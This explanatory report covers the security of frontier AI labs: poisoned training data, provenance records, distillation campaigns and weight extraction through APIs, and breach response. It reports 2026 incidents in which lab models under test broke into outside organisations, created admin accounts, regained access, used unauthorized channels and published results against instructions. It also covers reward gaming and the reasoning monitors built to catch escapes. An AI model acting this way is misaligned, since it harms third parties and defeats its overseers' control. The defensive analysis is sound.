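A lab can compare a stolen model with its own file, but if it suspects that its training data was poisoned, it has no clean version of the model to compare with, because the model learned the bad behaviour along with everything else. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that the lab also can't find the fault by inspecting the weights one at a time. It can test the model's behaviour, but it can't try every input that might trigger the bad behaviour.

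A lab can roll weights back to a clean state if it has kept its checkpoints and knows when the trouble started, although the same paper says this can't be done. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards, then resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Nobody had attacked the model, and the bad behaviour was visible, whereas a hidden backdoor could go unnoticed until every checkpoint the lab still had contained it.

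### Records of how a model was made

With ordinary software, an outsider can often repeat the build and check that the result has the same hash. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that nobody can do this with a trained model, because training involves randomness and a second run would produce different weights. Few outsiders could afford a second run anyway. The paper suggests dividing the pipeline into parts. Steps such as preparing the data and compressing the finished model can produce identical results each time, so outsiders can repeat and check them. Only training would then depend on a signed record of the data, code and machines involved.

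*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a small working system of this kind. It runs the training, computes hashes of the data and the resulting model, and signs a record that links them. Users have to choose from a few approved training programs, because anyone who could run their own code during training could falsify the record. This restriction would suit a frontier lab's researchers as poorly as verified builds do.

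A valid signature also offers little protection if an intruder controls the system that signs. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends SLSA, a build-security framework that grew out of Google's verified builds, as a "gold-standard" practice. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* reports that the malware in the TanStack attack could produce valid SLSA level 3 records. Even an accurate record of an intact file does not show whether the model has a backdoor, as *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes.

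Signed records are still worth keeping because they narrow the search after something goes wrong. If a data contractor discovers in June that an intruder altered its examples in March, the lab can look up which models were trained on them and which checkpoints predate their use.

### Buildings and hardware

Someone left alone with a server for a few minutes can remove a disk or attach a device to a cable. Data-centre operators therefore use guards, locked cages and cameras, and they can destroy failed disks on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer. They also have to watch visiting electricians and cooling engineers. An attacker who can't get in may still be able to cut the power, which can stop a training run.

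These precautions are designed for weights kept in the data centre. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected labs to stop this.

Attackers can also compromise a building before it opens. In 1985 the United States halted work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure. The embassy didn't open until 2000, after American workers had replaced its top floors. A lab that wants protection from states has to consider who builds its data centres and who delivers its servers.

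Many protections cost little to include in a building's design but a lot to add later. Architects have to decide early where cables enter, which rooms need shielding against stray signals, and whether visitors can reach one customer's machines without passing another's. Moving walls or rewiring later would mean switching off chips that the lab needs every day. The draft SL5 standard requires each enclave to fit within one building, so the building's size limits how many chips can work on a model there. Chip features also have to be requested early, and a lab that asks too late has to wait for a later generation.

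Thiergart thought there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so the lab would have to buy foreign parts and find ways to check them. She also thought engineers wouldn't agree to live beside data centres in the desert, so researchers would need a remote connection, which the security team must guard. She wanted much simpler systems, because each extra component gives an attacker another place to look for flaws. She estimated in 2025 that the effort was already about three years late.

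### NIST's control overlays

A data-centre operator with several AI customers may get a different list of security demands from each. A government standard would provide a common list to put in contracts. NIST is writing one as a set of overlays, each of which selects and adapts controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue for a particular kind of system. RAND and the SL5 Task Force also used that catalogue.

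NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it issued *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline covering predictive AI, and took comments until February 13. In October it renamed the project after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As of October 20, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered the January outline and listed no public draft.

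NIST plans five overlays, covering generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The developers' overlay matters most to a frontier lab, but NIST didn't start with it. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes, "resources pending", to link that overlay's controls to existing guidance on secure development and misuse. Until that overlay appears, a lab can write RAND's 262 SL3 controls into its contracts. RAND chose those controls to prevent the theft of weights, so they may do less against poisoned data.

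## Copying a model through its public interface

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the lab or its suppliers. It opens an account, asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. RAND counted this technique, called distillation, among AI-specific attacks. Labs also routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

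### How distillation works

The copier trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The student already handles language well at the start. To copy a skill, such as fixing bugs, the copier writes prompts that call for it, discards the teacher's bad answers, and trains the student on the rest.

Copying can require relatively few of a model's answers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers can also use the copied model to grade the new model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*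 (2026), DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric to get scores for reinforcement learning.

Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, including any abilities the lab was holding back, while a distiller gets only an imitation of the skills it asked about. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the imitation's quality depends partly on how many answers the distiller can collect and how much computing power it has. The distiller also has to collect new answers whenever the original model improves. When Anthropic released a new model while the Chinese company MiniMax was collecting answers from Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

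The student may not learn the teacher's refusals, and the teacher's developer can't monitor the student's users. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* adds that a student trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that are also useful for cyberattacks. A lab therefore can't keep dangerous abilities from spreading just by having its model refuse dangerous requests.

An egress limit set to protect the weights doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because the copier takes the answers that the lab sells. A single request also isn't enough to identify a copier. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which a real analyst might well send. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. This kind of detection is much better at finding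 large campaigns than small ones, since one busy account could collect 5,000 answers in a few weeks.

### Recovering weights through the interface

In 2024 researchers showed that customers could recover some of a model's weights. A language model's last layer turns a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 50,000 tokens or more. Because all the scores are computed from the same short list, they have fixed linear relationships to each other. Someone who sees the scores for enough prompts can work out the length of the list and, up to a change of coordinates, the weights of the last layer.

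Commercial interfaces didn't return all the scores, but some returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues combined these two features to reconstruct the missing scores. They recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost less than $2,000.

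"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" suggested that providers forbid the use of logit bias and log probabilities in the same request, and OpenAI and Google introduced similar defences. The paper's attack recovered only a model's last layer. In a trillion-weight model that turned 10,000 hidden numbers into scores for 200,000 tokens, that layer would hold two billion weights, or 0.2% of the total. Distillation has since become a much larger problem.

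### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

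| Company | When | What the agencies say it was after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agent skills for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Software engineering and mathematics; data from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation |
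| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agent skills for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Reasoning, from billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 output |

The American labs restrict access from China, so the companies used "transfer stations", according to the agencies. These are a grey market of services that forward requests and hide their origin. The companies also went through cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes automatically when a lab blocked one. To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

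Two entries make the agencies' lists less reliable as a record of which models were used to build which, though they do little to undermine the general accusation. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later versions of R1 or V3. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and adapt.

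Anthropic had already accused three of the six companies in February. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, the best known of the three, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It attributed the exchanges to the companies using internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The counts include only exchanges that Anthropic found and could attribute. The agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence.

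The other labs have published less. Google has described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, OpenAI said that in 2026 it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose significantly over the summer. These figures can't show which lab has lost most, because accounts and queries aren't comparable and a distiller who loses one account can open another.

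The accused companies said little. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

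### Checking, limiting and watching accounts

Labs can require customers to verify their identity. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. Honest students and small companies therefore face stricter checks too. Determined copiers can still get access through third parties. ASIS International reports that a House of Representatives committee found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after the labs tightened their controls.

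A cap on each account's requests also does little against a large pool of accounts. If 24,000 accounts each sent 100 requests a day, they would reach Anthropic's total of 16 million in a week. A much lower cap would hinder anyone who uses the model all day for work.

Developers can look for accounts that behave alike. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some signs the agencies recommend watching for, including use around the clock with no idle periods, and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. An honest company that runs agents overnight could also show round-the-clock use. One proxy network that Anthropic found managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the pattern harder to see.

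Suppose a lab has ten million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the honest ones. It will flag 21,600 distillers and 10,000 innocent customers. (The rates are invented, but a real detector would have the same difficulty.)

### Giving suspects worse answers

If the lab bans those 10,000 customers, they will complain, and the lab can correct its mistake. But the agencies also recommend less visible measures, such as limiting how deeply the model reasons for a suspect, varying the style of its answers, or switching the suspect to a weaker model without telling them. An innocent customer might then pay for months of worse answers and never find out why.

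The reason for the secrecy is that distillers open another account when they learn of a ban, but may train on poor data if they don't notice a change. However, the agencies say these companies already test the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures, so they may notice a change sooner than an honest customer who has no reason to check.

Safety researchers' work is especially at risk of being mistaken for distillation, because they may send thousands of similar prompts and ask a model to explain its reasoning. If the lab quietly alters the answers, the researchers will publish findings about a model that ordinary customers don't use. The agencies say labs should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. That works for evaluators with a contract, but a lab won't recognise an independent researcher using an ordinary account.

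Labs can also add controlled noise to every answer, a method known as differential privacy. They then do not need to guess which users are distilling the model, but the noise can make answers less accurate for everyone.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. These reasoning traces often contain steps that the final answer leaves out, so they make good training data. OpenAI compared student models trained on its models' exact traces with students trained only on what users normally see, such as answers and summaries of the reasoning. The students trained on the traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

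OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning traces, and distillers try to make the models repeat them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort, which began in early July 2026. The operators extracted the hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

In November OpenAI reported that it had trained its newer models to refuse such requests and added software that checks inputs and outputs. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and the results combine six attacking models. The improvement is large,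 but people with months to spare may find methods that the six models didn't. Distillers can also still train on the models' answers.

Customers also lose something when a lab hides its model's reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that developers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders, before the agent does anything destructive. O'Shei concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable. A summary may be enough for many purposes, but developers then have to trust the lab not to leave out anything important.

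The new protections also tie hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the interface drops the reasoning that came after it. This stops a distiller from changing the question and asking the model to explain its earlier reasoning. It may also inconvenience an honest developer who shortens a long conversation to save money.

### Comparing notes with other labs

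A copying campaign spread over several labs may look small to each of them. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are working together to stop such campaigns. They can exchange internet addresses, domains and the timing of requests without sharing whole conversations. But customers may not expect a lab to share data about them with its competitors, and a customer wrongly flagged by one lab could have trouble with all of them.

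Sharing evidence won't stop someone who copies a model without ever contacting a lab. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks fairly simple to stop but points out that companies can buy other people's conversations with a model. The original customer may have given a real name, paid with a valid card and used the model normally.

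### Theft, breach of terms or competition

Anthropic calls the campaigns illicit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in July, writing that covert, industrial-scale distillation could "cross the line into IP theft" and lead to sanctions. Reuters, however, states that distillation is not illegal. The clearest case against the Chinese companies is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission.

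China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry accuses Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. But many Chinese developers publish their weights for others to build on, whereas the American labs forbid the distillation they are complaining about. xAI is a better example for the ministry, because OpenAI says that Elon Musk admitted in court to training xAI's models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

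Just Security distinguishes legitimate distillation from campaigns that use fraudulent accounts and deliberately get around a lab's defences. This seems the most useful distinction, because lying about who you are to get a service is wrong whatever you do with the answers. It doesn't settle whether a customer who signs up honestly and trains a rival model has done anything worse than break a contract. The labs' complaint about that customer is also a little awkward, since they trained their own models partly on text scraped from other people's websites.

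People disagree just as much about how far distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. A gap of that size is consistent with either copying or capable engineers working with fewer chips.

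The labs can count the answers that someone collected, but they can't tell how much those answers improved the student model. To find out, a Chinese company would have to train the same model with and without them and publish the results. Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that people mistake progress made through distillation for proof that the limits have failed. Beijing presents the same progress as the result of self-reliance. Distillation almost certainly helped, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause of the progress.

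Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work in their own country and leave developers there waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

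### Whose job it is

The CISO's team already knows how to link accounts, trace proxies and exchange evidence with other companies, and OpenAI published its account of the July campaign under the heading "Security". But product managers make most of the decisions that determine how easy distillation is. They choose what the interface returns, how many requests a subscription buys and how much proof of identity a new customer must give. A generous flat-price subscription attracts both distillers and honest heavy users.

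Legal and policy staff write the terms of service, decide which countries the company sells to and deal with governments. They also judge how strongly the company can accuse a named competitor. A CISO can recommend hiding the model's reasoning or giving suspects a weaker model, but shouldn't make either decision alone. A suspect may be an honest customer whom the company has promised the better model.

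## Detecting a breach and responding to it

When a lab catches someone distilling its model, it can at least close the account. It has no similar way to cut off someone who has already copied the weights, so its best chance is to notice the copying before it finishes.

Handling a breach involves noticing it, stopping it, working out what was taken, preserving evidence, warning people, deciding what else to shut down, and repairing the damage. These tasks overlap and sometimes conflict. For example, wiping a server removes an intruder but can also destroy the only record of what the intruder took.

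There is no public account of a frontier lab responding to an intruder who stole its weights. The nearest evidence is one break-in and several incidents in which the labs' own models were the intruders.

| What happened | When | When the lab found out | Whom it told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff in April 2023, and the board; the public learned from the press in July 2024 |
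| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | Alert on July 19, cause found on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 |
| Anthropic's models got into three organisations | From April 2026 | July 23–24, 2026 | The organisations on July 27 (it could reach only two at first), the public on July 30 |
| OpenAI's models accessed an Australian government portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | The Australian government on September 10 |

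### Noticing the breach

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI's security team to its own test agents. The team asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered through this exchange that it was the attacker.

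Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes earlier chances that OpenAI missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a server. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

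The tools raised the alarm, but people misjudged it or didn't pass it on, so more sensors would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using lessons from the incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different incident.

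Anthropic's failure was simpler, because it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and it found all three incidents by the following day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. In a letter, the office of Congressman Greg Casar complains that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

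A theft of weights should leave more distinctive traces. An unfamiliar program might request the decryption key, or a server might send out a steady stream of data at night. A lab can also plant decoys, such as a fake checkpoint that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. OpenAI says it is adding similar tripwires to its research systems.

The longer a breach goes undetected, the more a thief can copy. Eight days passed between the start of the Hugging Face break-in and the alert at OpenAI. In that time, a thief copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte a second would get about 69% of it. If he first compressed the file to 144 gigabytes, he would finish on the second day.

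### Stopping it

An engineer who sees a suspicious transfer from the production cluster at night may have to choose between letting it run and taking a product offline for millions of people. If she has to wake an executive for approval first, any thief has more time to copy the weights.

When OpenAI's systems raise one of their most severe alerts about model behaviour, the people on call are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By contrast, the test on June 27 continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

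The same rule would work for a suspected theft of weights, but only if the lab also limits the rate of outgoing data. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could take more than two terabytes in half an hour. If the lab capped the rate at one megabyte per second, the thief would get 1.8 gigabytes in that time, less than 0.2% of the one-terabyte model.

Responders sometimes watch an intruder before they act, because closing one route warns the intruder to switch to another. This is reasonable when the intruder is only exploring. But once the intruder starts copying weights out, the lab loses more of the file every hour it waits, so it should cut the connection first and look for other routes afterwards.

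An intruder may well have footholds that responders haven't found. On July 19, some of OpenAI's agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The company then started rebuilding the affected systems from scratch, which is slower than removing known footholds but also deals with any that nobody has found.

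OpenAI also had to secure the model most responsible. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and restricted access to the weights. On July 29 it found another checkpoint from the family still running with little traffic. A lab that doesn't know where all the copies of its models are can't secure them quickly in an emergency, including when the threat comes from the model itself.

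### Working out what left

Before wiping a machine, responders should copy its disk and, if possible, its memory. When OpenAI took the compromised server offline on July 5, it preserved the storage. Logs should be kept on a separate system that an intruder can't edit, and the lab has to keep them for a long time. If an intruder has been inside for a year and the logs go back only 90 days, nobody can reconstruct what he did in the first nine months. The recorder at OpenAI poses the same problem, since prosecutors say Alfozan had been recording for weeks before the company found the device.

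After a suspected theft of weights, the team has to compare several records, including key management records of which programs could decrypt the file and network records of how much data went where. If an intruder had access to decrypted weights for three weeks but only two gigabytes left the network, the intruder probably doesn't have a working copy of a large model. If the network records are missing, the lab may never know whether the model was stolen. It then has to decide whether to act as though it was, which could frighten people over a theft that never happened.

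AI can read logs much faster than people can, but Hugging Face's investigators couldn't use the best commercial models. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers blocked because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A frontier lab can give its responders a model with fewer refusals, but it should set this up in advance, on machines that an intruder in the main network can't reach.

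Early findings are often wrong or incomplete. OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face in its first statement on July 21, and a week later it added that the models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. Anthropic's count of its own incidents rose from three to four. In July the company thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it later wrote in a fuller assessment that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

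Outside investigators can check a lab's account of a breach, but the lab may decide what they examine. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. They produced 91 pages on the attack, but the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June fell outside that period.

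### When the copy is already gone

If the thief has an unencrypted copy, or an encrypted copy and the key, the lab can only make the stolen model less useful or less harmful, and other people do most of that work.

The lab should decide in advance whom to warn about a breach of each model, because the right people depend on what the model can do.

| What the stolen model does well | Who needs to know | What they could do |
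| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding software flaws | Makers of widely used software, national cyber agencies | Use the same model to find and fix flaws first |
| Helping with biological weapons | Health and security agencies, companies that make DNA to order | Screen orders more carefully, watch for outbreaks |
| Automating AI research | The lab's own government | Reconsider how far ahead it thinks its rivals are |
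| Anything requiring a large cluster | Cloud companies | Look for customers running the stolen file |

These warnings would work better with some preparation. Cloud companies can search for a stolen model only if the thief runs it on their machines and the lab can tell them how to recognise it, for instance by a hidden mark in the weights. Software makers need secure access to the model and staff to deal with the flaws it finds. A lab that waits until after a theft to negotiate these arrangements would lose the weeks when the warning is most useful.

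Warning people publicly also carries risks, because the thief learns that the lab knows about the theft, and other criminals learn that a copy of the weights exists and may be for sale. Warning defenders privately first therefore makes sense, but private warnings leak too, and some of the people at risk won't be on anyone's contact list.

### Telling other people

OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). According to a New York Times report, reprinted as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), they didn't tell the public or the FBI because the intruder had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual with no known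 ties to a foreign government.

The first reason is a normal test for most companies, but it suits an AI lab badly because a thief could take all of a model's weights without touching any customer data. The second reason depends on the executives having identified the intruder correctly, and they did not involve the FBI, which might have been able to check.

The 2026 incidents show that disclosing a breach promptly can help other companies. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in, and three organisations learned about intrusions they might otherwise never have discovered. If OpenAI had kept quiet for as long as it did about the 2023 break-in, Anthropic might have gone on running tests with an open internet connection.

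OpenAI hasn't always been so quick. It took at least ten days to tell the government after learning about the Australian portal. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another case, in which an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them publicly. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later, and in the meantime it had praised the model's mathematics without mentioning the problem.

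### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. They differ most on whether the theft of model weights counts as one.

| Rule | Does a theft of weights count? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |
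| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Only if it results in death or injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies choose to sign | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | First report within five days of learning that the model was involved | The EU's AI Office |

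California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident to include exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Under that definition, a lab that finds a spy has copied its best model has no duty to tell California until someone is hurt or killed. By then it may be impossible to show that the stolen model caused the harm. The 24-hour rule doesn't seem to help, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

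New York nearly went further. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, summarised by National Law Review, listed the theft of model weights as an incident without requiring an injury. The final definition does require one, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor counted the 72 hours from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a lab that took three weeks to reach that conclusion could still report on time.

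The reports can be short. According to IRMI, New York's form will require the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California requires the same information and exempts the reports from its public records law, so a lab can report there without alerting the thief or the lab's competitors.

Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, argued that even the Hugging Face break-in seemingly wouldn't qualify under the state laws, because legislators set the bar so high that almost nothing does. The same seems true of a theft of weights. A state could require reports of such thefts. A high bar may keep an office from overlooking an important report among hundreds of trivial ones, but thefts of frontier weights should be rare, so reporting them should create little paperwork.

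The European code is therefore the most useful of the three, although it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A lab's own plan should set a shorter deadline for warning defenders than any of these, because a thief with enough chips could be running the model on the day of the theft.

### Treating a test as a dangerous system

The incidents showed that the model being tested can be the danger. Before July 2026, a CISO could reasonably have given test environments low priority for protection, because they held made-up companies and fictional secrets, with little worth stealing. Anthropic concluded that labs increasingly need to hold these environments to the same security standard as any other system their models run in.

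Labs switch off safeguards when they test models' hacking ability, which can make the models much more likely to attack their surroundings. OpenAI later measured this tendency in the test behind the Hugging Face incident and found that it could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The lab would learn less about what a thief could do with the weights if it left those protections on, so it has to put protections around the test instead.

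Both companies used to read records after a test, and now monitor the model during the test so that they can stop it. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company can rely on the model to stop itself. Of the three Claude models in the July disclosure, only the newest stopped after working out that its target was real.

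The companies also stopped some of their training. On July 25 OpenAI ended all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, and in August it announced a pause in some training of models it meant to release. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August. OpenAI's further pause in September suggests that the first repairs were not enough.

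These pauses gave security teams time, but the teams also needed people. In early April, before anyone knew about the incidents, Anthropic had begun an effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic says its security team led the effort, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and engineers could return only after their team had met strict criteria. Most teams had met them by early summer.

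This is a good example of a security team getting what it needed before a disaster. But the effort concentrated on Anthropic's own systems and, by the company's account, overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The first of the three incidents happened in the month the effort began.

The CISO also can't fix all of this alone. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI's new response plan therefore names the safety, security and research teams that must take part, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Restart approval matters because OpenAI had restarted its tests two days after finding the compromised server in July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

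### Rehearsals and hired attackers

A lab can find some of these weaknesses before an incident. The cheapest way is a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle a breach talk through an invented one. The organiser might start with an alert like the one on June 27 and ask the on-call engineer what she would do. An hour later in the story, a journalist calls, and someone finds that the only person who can cancel the encryption keys is on a plane. These exercises are good at revealing missing phone numbers and unclear authority, but people are more willing to switch off a product in an exercise than in a real incident.

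A red team tests the defences by attacking them. The lab uses its own staff or hires outsiders, and gives them a goal and some rules. For weights, the goal could be to copy a worthless file of the same size as a real checkpoint, stored and encrypted in the same way. Only a few people should know about the exercise, because defenders who expect an attack will watch more closely than usual. The lab then measures how long the defenders took to notice the attack, how long they took to stop the transfer, and how much data had left by then.

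Attackers hired to test a lab's defenses work under contract for a few weeks and can't threaten an engineer's family, limits that a foreign intelligence service doesn't have. A lab also needs to run many tests before it can conclude much from catching every simulated theft. If it catches 20 out of 20, its detection system could still miss about one in seven, since a system with that miss rate would have a 5% chance of catching all 20.

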